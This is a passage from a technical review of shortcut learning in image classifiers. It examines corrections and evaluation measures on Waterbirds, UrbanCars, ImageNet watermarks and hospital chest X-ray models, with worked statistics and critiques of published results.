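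Refitting the last layer on skewed data could therefore undo the correction by restoring the background's old weight. SHIFT passed a similar test on the biographies because it had deleted the gender features before the refit. A strong penalty on the weights reduces this risk. Qiu and colleagues found that, with such a penalty, even retraining on the original, skewed data improved robustness, although Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly better results with held-out data.

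### When the last layer is not enough

Retraining the last layer can't help if the earlier layers never learned the core feature. In the hardest domino images, the bottom half was a small photograph of a car or truck, and the digit on top always matched the label. With these images, the retrained last layer couldn't recover the core feature well.

Qiu and colleagues explain why a strong shortcut slows the learning of other features. Let λ be the share of training examples in which the shortcut and the core feature agree. In their simplified network, once the shortcut has been learned, the gradient for learning the core feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 1 when λ is 0.5, 0.19 when λ is 0.95, 0.04 when λ is 0.99, and zero when λ is 1, because the shortcut then predicts every label. This suggests that much of the 94.0% accuracy on grey images, for the network trained only on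 matching backgrounds, came from ImageNet pretraining.

A noisy core feature causes a different problem. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from a core feature and a shortcut, each of which tracks the number with some random error. The best predictor on the training data gives the core feature the share

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

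of the weight, where η_c is the size of the core feature's error and η_s that of the shortcut's. The shortcut gets the rest. This is the usual rule for averaging two measurements, in which the more precise one counts for more.

If the second-to-last layer has room for only one feature, it stores this mixture. With η_c = 0.1 and η_s = 0.2, the mixture is 80% core. When the shortcut stops tracking the label, only its random error is left, and the new last layer must scale the mixture up by 1.25 to restore the core part to full strength. The shortcut then adds an error of 0.2 × 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.05. With the two error sizes swapped, the mixture is only 20% core, so the last layer must multiply it by 5, and the shortcut adds an error of 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, twice the core feature's own error.

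Waterbirds is on the easy side of this line, because the bird's species determines the label exactly, while the background suggests the wrong label 5% of the time. Medical images can easily be on the other side. A photograph doesn't always show whether a mole is malignant, but in the ISIC archive every mole pictured with a bandage was harmless. Ye and colleagues found that, on dominoes with a noisy core feature, ordinary training before the retraining gave worse results than using the ImageNet features unchanged. Their remedy is to freeze some features learned without labels and train only the rest.

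Other shortcuts are too widespread to correct by retraining one layer. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture. When shape and texture pointed to different objects, Kirichenko and colleagues' network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### What equal accuracy can hide

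A network can score 90% in all four groups and still change its answer on up to 20% of birds when the background is swapped. Take 100 waterbirds and show the network each one on water and on land. It gets 90 right each time. If it misses the same ten birds both times, the background changes nothing. But if it misses ten on water and a different ten on land, swapping the background changes the answer for 20 birds. With two classes,

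flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2o

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates on the two backgrounds and *o* is the share of birds that the network misses on both. The example is arithmetic, not a measurement. The Waterbirds test set shows each bird on one background only, so it can't reveal how much the errors overlap. Testers could measure it, though, because the outlines of all the birds are public and anyone can paste the same bird onto a second background.

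By the same formula, the flip rate is at most 14.2% if no group's error exceeds 7.1%, as in the retrained network, and the birds on the two backgrounds are comparable. Worst-group accuracy therefore has to be very high to be good evidence against reliance on the background, and a fairly high value is only weak evidence.

The example also needs a background that helps the model classify some birds and hurts it on others. If the bird's score and the background's score add up, water pushes every bird towards "waterbird". All the changed answers for waterbirds then go the same way, and the flip rate equals the accuracy gap. Since the sum was a good approximation in ordinary networks, large hidden flip rates may be rare there. The approximation would have to be checked again after a correction.

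Low worst-group accuracy also does not by itself show that a network learned the shortcut from its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on grey images, from which it could not learn the link between birds and backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on the usual test set was still only 75.2%, about the same as the biased network's 73.8%. Unfamiliar backgrounds probably confused it, although it may also have learned from ImageNet to associate some birds with water.

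*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses Waterbirds to simulate a licensing scheme in which developers must provide statistical evidence that their classifiers don't rely on the background. If that evidence consisted of group accuracies alone, a classifier with 90% accuracy in every group would look the same whether its flip rate was 20% or zero.

### The smallest test group

An accuracy *p* measured on *n* images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for Group DRO, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and 63.7% for ordinary training, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Both standard errors imply that the worst group has roughly 640 test images. The 95% interval for Group DRO runs from about 89.2% to 93.6%.

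That interval includes the 92.9% accuracy of last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.2 points, but this covers only the variation between five runs on the same test birds. The choice of test birds adds a standard error of about 1.0 point. If the two scores came from separate test sets, the standard error of their difference would be 1.5 points, the same as the difference. Comparing the two networks' answers bird by bird would be more precise.

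Taking the minimum biases the result slightly downward. If a network's true accuracy on waterbirds were 90% on both backgrounds, the lower of the two measured accuracies would average about 89.3%.

Differences between laboratories are much larger than either effect. For ordinary training of a ResNet-50, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% or 63.7%, depending on the settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% from a later rerun. A correction that reaches 85% is therefore an improvement of 10 to 25 points, depending on the baseline, so a paper should always report its own baseline.

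### Labels for the groups

Computing worst-group accuracy requires labeling the artifact in every test image, and nearly all the methods also use such labels for tuning. It is easy to underestimate how many labels this takes. Sagawa and colleagues set aside 20% of the original training photographs for validation, about 1,200 images. They split each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, so about 140 of these images show waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the much larger training set.

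Real validation data would be as skewed as the training data and contain about 14 such birds. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 14 birds is 8 points, so choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be largely guesswork. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be noisier in practice. Last-layer retraining would also work less well, because a balanced set with 14 birds per group has only 56 images.

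Using equal numbers of images from each group also doesn't guarantee a good training set. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to pick a small training set from Waterbirds, fixed the number of images from each group and varied which ones were included. Worst-group accuracy was 52.2% with the difficult images and 64.0% with the easy ones.

Worst-group accuracy does not reveal shortcuts that nobody has labelled. Suppose 90% of the waterbirds are small in the picture because photographers could not get close, and a network calls every large bird a landbird. It misses the other 10% on both backgrounds, so both waterbird groups have 90% accuracy. That figure does not show that size is the cause of the errors. Labelling size as well would split the groups again, and only about six of the 56 birds in the rarest training group would be large in the picture. Test sets with two labelled shortcuts,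 such as UrbanCars, exist for this reason.

Approximate labels may be good enough for training. Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA with a label for lipstick instead of gender, plus four irrelevant labels such as eyeglasses, which divided the data into 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used the gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training. They still needed the real gender labels to measure worst-group accuracy.

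Other methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice, for example, treats misclassified training images as the ones that lack the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, argue that this assumption may not hold, and that a network that fits its training data perfectly leaves no misclassified images to use. They instead cluster the activations, assuming that images with the same shortcut lie close together, and then prune the connections that keep the clusters apart. They report better worst-group accuracy than other label-free methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and the ISIC skin images.

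Success on Waterbirds is weak evidence for methods that infer the rare group from an early stage of training, because the dataset's shortcut is much simpler than its core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that these methods work well when the shortcut is much simpler, since the network learns it first. When the two features were closer in difficulty, the network learned them at the same time. The overlap between the inferred and the real rare group (shared images divided by all images in either) then stayed below 0.5, and worst-group accuracy didn't improve.

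### Whether the benchmarks agree

Waterbirds is one of several benchmarks for this problem, and a method that does well on one often does badly on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with results on CelebA, and negatively correlated with results on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

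They propose three requirements for a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To decide which problems are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut:

K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model) ]

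The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on rare groups. K is high if this makes the correct answers in the worst group much more probable. For example, if the ordinary network gives the correct label for an image of a waterbird on land a 20% probability and the reweighted one gives it 70%, the log ratio for that image is 1.25.

K was 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and 1.35 for the chest X-rays of CheXpert, but close to zero for MultiNLI (−0.15) and for ImageNetBG (−0.01), a set of ImageNet photographs meant to test reliance on backgrounds. For Waterbirds, K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, as it should. ImageNetBG failed all three requirements, and MultiNLI failed the third. Waterbirds met all three and had the joint highest score on the third, which paired it with Citybirds, a copy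 the researchers made with urban and rural backgrounds. The two sets may agree partly because they have the same birds.

The best method differs even between these two very similar benchmarks. LISA, which trains on blends of images, was best on Waterbirds with 87.0%, and reweighting was best on Citybirds with 90.5%. However, reweighting scored 86.7% on Waterbirds, 0.3 points behind LISA, and the standard error with 640 test birds is 1.3 points. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks probably comes from this kind of noise. But noise can't explain a negative correlation with NICO++ (K = −0.47), where something other than the shortcut seems to make the task hard.

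No method exceeded 87.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' own runs, so last-layer retraining scored at least six percentage points lower than in its original paper.

They advise someone with a new data set to compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and use the method that does best there. They tested this on eight data sets and report that it gave the best result on five. One of those is a tie, and on the other four the gain over the better of two simpler rules was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. On MetaShift, a set of pictures of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, following the advice gave 72.3%, while one of the simpler rules gave 80.0%. Matching benchmarks to problems is sensible, but these results hardly show that K is the right way to do it. Computing K also requires group labels.

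Researchers still use the same benchmarks in 2026. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) both test on Waterbirds and CelebA. The first also uses coloured digits and a collection of online comments, and the second uses the ISIC images and two digit sets. Bell and colleagues argue, however, that nobody should use CelebA, because its gender labels are binary and come from outside annotators. Both papers sort methods by the group labels they need, which makes comparisons fairer than a single ranking would.

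*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) shows the Waterbirds pictures to Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles images and text, and instructs it to ignore the background. *SwordBench* (2026) uses the pictures to test concept directions like the CAVs in the skin-lesion networks. When its researchers chose the example images at random, the directions for "land" and "water" matched the type of bird instead of the background. The researchers avoided this by comparing birds of the same kind on different backgrounds.

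## UrbanCars: correcting one shortcut when there are two

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, so a network that stops using it has little left to rely on except the bird. Real photographs often contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a data set called UrbanCars to test how correcting one shortcut affects a network's use of a second.

Each image shows a car in the centre, against an urban or country background, with an urban or country object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as trucks and vans). Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country ones include forest roads. Urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs, and country ones include cows and horses. In the 8,000 training images, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object,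 independently of the background. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25% (20 images). In the test set, all combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images in which both clues mislead, so Li and colleagues report three gaps. Each gap is the accuracy on one kind of image minus the average accuracy (weighted as in the training data). The three kinds are images with only an uncommon background, images with only an uncommon object, and images with both.

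An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 averaged 97.6% accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points with an uncommon background, 11.2 points with an uncommon object, and 69.2 points with both. The last drop is far larger than the other two combined because each shortcut can make up for the other. Suppose the car adds 2 to the score for the right answer, and the background and the object each add 1.5 if they match and subtract 1.5 if they don't. The score is 5 when both match, 2 when one misleads, and −1 when both do. A test that changes only the background would make this network look fairly robust.

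### Corrections for one of the two shortcuts

Li and colleagues gave several correction methods labels for the background, for the object, or for both. Three of the methods appeared in the Waterbirds experiments: group DRO, the balanced subset and last-layer retraining. The fourth, domain-independent training, trains a separate final classifier for each value of the shortcut. These are the results, in percent for average accuracy and in points for the gaps:

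| Correction | Labels used | Average accuracy | Gap, uncommon background | Gap, uncommon object | Gap, both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Balanced subset | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
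| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Balanced subset | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Balanced subset | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
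| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Every method with labels for only one shortcut narrowed that shortcut's gap and widened the other's. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

With object labels, the balanced subset raised accuracy on images with two misleading clues from 28.4% to 30.7%, but lowered it from 82.3% to 32.9% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy would have shown only the small improvement.

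Labels for both shortcuts solve most of the problem, but using them to balance the data leaves only around 80 training images. The balanced subset needs equal numbers from all eight combinations of car, background and object, and the two rarest have about ten images each. The small training set explains the balanced subset's average accuracy of 71.1%.

### A wider gap does not always mean more reliance

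Li and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as increased reliance on the uncorrected shortcut, but the gap for one shortcut also depends on how much the other one helps. In the example above, suppose a correction makes the network ignore the object and leaves the background's weight at 1.5. An image with a misleading background and a matching object used to score 2 and now scores 0.5, so noise can more easily push it to the wrong answer. The background gap widens even though the background's influence is unchanged. The score for an image with two misleading clues rises from −1 to 0.5.

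If the network ignores the object completely, the gap for an uncommon background should equal the gap for both. The two gaps were nearly equal with domain-independent training and object labels, at −36.1 and −35.8.

A fairer measure is the difference in accuracy between common and uncommon backgrounds, averaged over both kinds of object. It can be calculated from the published figures, because the average accuracy determines the accuracy on images where both clues match. By this measure, the background's effect was about 37 points in the uncorrected network. After correction with object labels, it was 38 points for domain-independent training, 39 for last-layer retraining, 44 for group DRO and 64 for the balanced subset. Only the balanced subset clearly made the network more dependent on the background. When background labels were used instead, domain-independent training reduced the object's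 effect from 33 points to 28, although the object gap more than doubled.

By the same calculation, CF+F, a method that trains on edited images, reduced the background's average effect from 37 points to 18. The gap for both shortcuts together shrank from −69.2 to −19.4. Li and colleagues say that CF+F amplifies the background shortcut because the background gap went from −15.3 to −16.0, but that 0.7-point change is well within the noise. If the test set has 1,000 images, each single-shortcut gap is based on 250 of them and has a standard error of over two points.

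As with Waterbirds, testers could also measure reliance directly, by swapping the background behind the same car and object, then the object, then both.

### Corrections without shortcut labels

Some methods infer the rare groups from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. When there are two shortcuts, the result depends on how long that network trains. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice, one of these methods, had a background gap of −8.1 and an object gap of −13.3 when its first network trained for one pass, and gaps of −23.3 and −5.3 when it trained for two. A tester who checked only the background would have concluded that the method worked with one pass and backfired with two.

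General-purpose augmentation can also make things worse. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, narrowed the object gap to −4.8 but widened the background gap to −45.0. Accuracy with two misleading clues fell to about 10%. Here the background gap and the accuracy both worsened, which is much better evidence of increased reliance on the background.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on shared features, one for each kind of training image (background swapped, object swapped, or unedited). Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image contains and weights the final layers accordingly. The gaps were −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. This is a strong result without labels for individual images, but the designer must know which shortcuts exist and be able to edit them. The experiment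 doesn't test a third, unlisted shortcut.

### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Li and colleagues also looked for several shortcuts in ImageNet, a natural data set. One was the Chinese watermark on cartons, which Anders and colleagues had used in their poisoned tests. The watermark appears on many of the training photographs of cartons but on none in the validation set. ResNet-50 classified 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

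To measure the effect, they laid a transparent watermark over every validation image, creating ImageNet-W. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut". It did not have to match the text on the cartons, because the models also responded to watermarks with different text. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models tested, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average. One version of CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 points on cartons. Similar watermarks appear on cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train other versions of CLIP.

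The watermark can contribute to the overall drop both by suggesting "carton" and by obscuring the picture. In that version of CLIP, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points, so nearly all the lost answers must have gone to other classes. The rise in carton accuracy is more specific to the shortcut, but it is noisy because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each image changes accuracy by two percentage points.

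Li and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50's last layer on images edited to break one shortcut at a time. They measured reliance on texture with images redrawn in the style of paintings, and reliance on background by replacing each object's background with one from a random class.

| Retraining images | Watermark: overall change | Watermark: change on cartons | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
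| Unedited | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermarks added | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Textures replaced | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Backgrounds replaced | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that correcting texture or background amplifies the watermark shortcut. The evidence is weak, because the increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to three photographs of cartons, and the overall drop changed by half a point or less. The table is more convincing evidence that each correction left the other shortcuts almost unchanged.

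Comparisons of whole networks showed larger changes. SWAG, a vision transformer trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, lost 19.8 points on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, compared with 50.4 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet. But its background gap was wider, at −10.4 compared with −5.4. Testing only the renditions would have made SWAG look more robust in general.

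### Testing for shortcuts that a correction did not target

A tester should at least measure every known shortcut before and after the correction, both separately and together. Two shortcuts require four kinds of test image per class, and each additional shortcut doubles that number. The separate tests find a shortcut that the correction has strengthened or exposed, while the joint test finds cases where the model could rely on either shortcut when the other was missing.

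This still leaves shortcuts that nobody has named, and a summary over the whole data set can hide them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for separate patterns within a data set. They train one network on the task, a second on the same task with data balanced for a suspected attribute such as gender, and a third to predict the attribute itself. They divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to each network. A shortcut is likely in squares whose importance to the first and third networks isn't explained by their importance to the second. They then cluster the images by the resulting maps. On five data sets, including Waterbirds and the ISIC skin images, they found several distinct patterns with different error rates. A tester could use the clusters to decide which images to inspect,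 but the method needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it is better at locating the forms of a known shortcut than at finding an unknown one.

### Removing a cue layer by layer

All these tests measure a network's answers. Another test is whether the correction acts at a point in the network where the cue can still be removed. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) studied this in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) trained on Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

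They start with pairs of images that differ only in the cue. For Waterbirds, the copy has the same bird on the opposite kind of background. For UrbanCars, it has either a new background or no object beside the car. They run both images through the network. At one layer, they take the activations at the cue's location in the original and replace them with those from the copy. The rest of the network then runs as usual. They repeat this separately for each layer, and calculate the *withdrawability* of the cue:

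W = [s(x) − s_swap(x)] / [s(x) − s(x′)]

Here s(x) is the score of the class the network predicted for the original image, s(x′) is the same class's score for the copy without the cue, and s_swap(x) is its score after the swap. If the score is 6 with the cue, 2 without it and 3 after the swap, W is (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 0.75, so the swap has undone three quarters of the cue's effect. Wang and Lu keep only pairs in which removing the cue lowers the score by at least 0.5, since W means little when the cue has little effect on the score.

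They also measure locality, the share of the difference between the two sets of activations that lies at the cue's location. It falls with depth because later layers combine information from different parts of the image. In 80% to 89% of the pairs, locality fell before withdrawability did, so at some stage traces of the cue had spread, but replacing the activations at its original location still removed much of its effect.

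The swap stopped working past a certain depth. Wang and Lu call this *evidence lock-in* and define its start as the first of three consecutive layers at which W is at most 0.2. They then compared corrections made before and after that point by a small network that replaces the activations at the cue's location with reconstructed cue-free ones. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last. The *cue residual* is the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction for the copy without the cue, divided by that distance before correction.

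| Data set | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Best layer came before lock-in | Worst-group gain, before vs after | Reduction in cue residual, before vs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 88.2% | 7.4 points | 0.22 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 91.0% | 8.6 points | 0.25 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 83.4% | 6.1 points | 0.18 |
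| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 86.7% | 7.0 points | 0.21 |

The depth varied between images, so Wang and Lu trained a second small network to choose the layer for each one. They call the complete method Evidence Reset. Their main comparison averages the results for the two architectures:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, cue residual | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, cue residual |
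|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | – | – | 72.1% | 0.60 |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Reset at the best fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |
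| Reset at the ideal layer | 94.8% | 0.09 | 79.1% | 0.12 |

Evidence Reset beat the best fixed layer by 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars. The comparison with the older methods is less fair because Evidence Reset also receives a mask showing where the cue is in every test image.

By the stated definition, an uncorrected network should have a cue residual of exactly 1, but ordinary training has 0.89 and 0.92. The Last Layer Ensemble result is also much lower than in the original paper. The gaps reported by Li and colleagues imply about 90.8% accuracy on images with two misleading clues, averaged over the two kinds of car, so the worse kind must have scored at least 81.6%. That is higher than the 77.3% for Evidence Reset. The networks and training differ, but a new method should be tested against the older one at its best. The main comparison also gives only one worst-group figure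 for UrbanCars and no separate gaps, so it can't show whether resetting one cue makes the network rely more on the other.

Lock-in results partly from how the swap works. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and normally classifies it from a separate class token, which collects information from the patches across the layers. Wang and Lu never swap that token, so swapping patches after the last block can't change the prediction, and W must be zero there whether or not the network could still discount the cue. The result for ResNet-50 is more surprising and would be worth checking independently, because that network's final layer averages over all positions, and a swapped Waterbirds background usually covers many of them.

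Lock-in, as Wang and Lu stress, concerns only control from the cue's original location, so it does not mean that the final layers have to use the cue. Last-layer retraining acts after nearly everything else in the network, yet in their comparison it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 89.8%. Its cue residual of 0.61 suggests that the background still affected the output a good deal, but the network had become much better at classifying birds in spite of it. The failure of a local swap is a reason to doubt other local edits at that depth, but it is weaker evidence about methods that reweight features from the whole image. These results come from a single recent preprint.

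### Where the shortcut is learned

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) also compares layers, but it changes the data each layer learns from instead of editing the layer's activations. It divides a network into six blocks and trains two copies in parallel, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut. The copies share some blocks, and only the unshared blocks learn from different data. Comparing errors on a clean test set then shows what each part contributes.

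*Encoding* is the reduction in error when the first few blocks learn from clean data while the later ones learn from skewed data. *Forgetting* is the error that remains when the first few blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data. Both are fractions of the extra error that the shortcut causes in the whole network.

In one experiment, a small vision transformer learned to recognise objects in images where a handwritten digit in the corner gave away the class. No single block held the shortcut. Training just one of the four middle blocks on clean data removed between 25% and 49% of the extra error, depending on the block. These reductions add up to about 151%, so they overlap. The shortcut seems to depend on the blocks in sequence, so correcting any one of them weakens it.

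In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, the last layer accounted for 0.4% of the encoding and 67.0% of the forgetting. The error on birds with random backgrounds was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. When only the last layer learned from clean data, about a third of the extra error remained, which works out to a total error of roughly 7.5%. This fits the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds.

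Wang and Lu follow one cue through a finished network, whereas Tsoy and Konstantinov measure how skewed data changes what each block learns. A block can therefore matter a lot during training even if a swap there has little effect later. Both studies found that the useful depth varies, between images for Wang and Lu, and between data sets and architectures for Tsoy and Konstantinov. Data set and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happened. Networks usually encoded the corner digits earlier than the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA. A correction that works at one layer for a timestamp may therefore need a different layer for a shortcut such as gender, so a tester should repeat the layer comparison for each shortcut.

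## Chest X-ray models tested at other hospitals

Nearly all the tests so far used images from the same collections as the training data, sometimes edited or rearranged. In practice, a classifier also has to work on images of other patients, taken on other machines. External-site validation tests it on data from an institution that supplied no training data.

An ordinary test set can't replace testing at other hospitals, because its images come from the same scanners, technicians and departments as the training images. If the original hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner, portable scans are correlated with disease in both the training and test sets, so a network that recognises the scanner does well on both.

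### Networks that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. It is the study behind the pneumonia example in the first section. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

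A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Ranking the test patients from NIH and Mount Sinai only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

The reason can be seen in the published figures. The AUC measures how often a network ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. In about 74% of such pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so a network can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. In about 25%, both patients are from the same hospital, and the network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. If it had ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, these figures would give a combined AUC of 0.931, which is the value that Zech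 and colleagues measured.

The network did at least as well in Indiana as at either of the two hospitals it was trained on, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that it read lungs worse there. The combined score of 0.931 was inflated because the network could also raise it by telling the two hospitals apart.

A second network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient was a strong clue but not a necessary one. When the researchers divided each NIH image into a grid of 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each square in the network's last layer also draws on the surrounding image, so the evidence is less local than this suggests. Removing the token from the images would therefore have left most of the shortcut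 in place.

The same problem exists within one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable ward scans from its portable emergency department scans without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images manually.

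They also tested the effect of prevalence directly. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
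| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Balancing the training set is a simple correction for the hospital shortcut. The network trained on the balanced set had the worst result on the ordinary test and the best in Indiana. The evidence for the Indiana result is much weaker, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The balanced network's 95% interval in Indiana, 0.645 to 0.819, overlaps those of all the other networks.

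### COVID-19 detectors and the shortcuts that travelled

In 2020, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, as in the RadEdit experiment. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

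The first data set combined 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. In the second, both the positive and negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain. Detectors trained on the first set lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Detectors trained on the second set also performed much worse on the first, although the second set's positive and negative images came from more similar sources.

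A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Performance dropped just as much with simpler networks, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts. The labels could also have meant different things. Published figures tend to show obvious cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

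They then tested whether the models relied on particular artifacts. Swapping the letters that mark left and right between a positive and a negative image moved the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the direction expected from each letter's usual source. This changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, which controlled for damage from the editing itself. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the picture, a position more typical of the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

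Some of these shortcuts existed in both data sets. In each, the patient's position differed in a similar way between positive and negative images, so relying on it could raise the score on the external test too. Networks could also recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease. That is plausible but goes a little beyond their measurements, because a network that can learn to recognise sex does not necessarily use it to detect COVID-19. Their warning that an external test can miss a shortcut is well supported.

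### Correcting for age, sex and race

These studies tested uncorrected networks. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a correction that works at one hospital still works at others. The suspected shortcuts were the patient's age, sex, race, and sex and race combined, all of which a network can detect in an X-ray.

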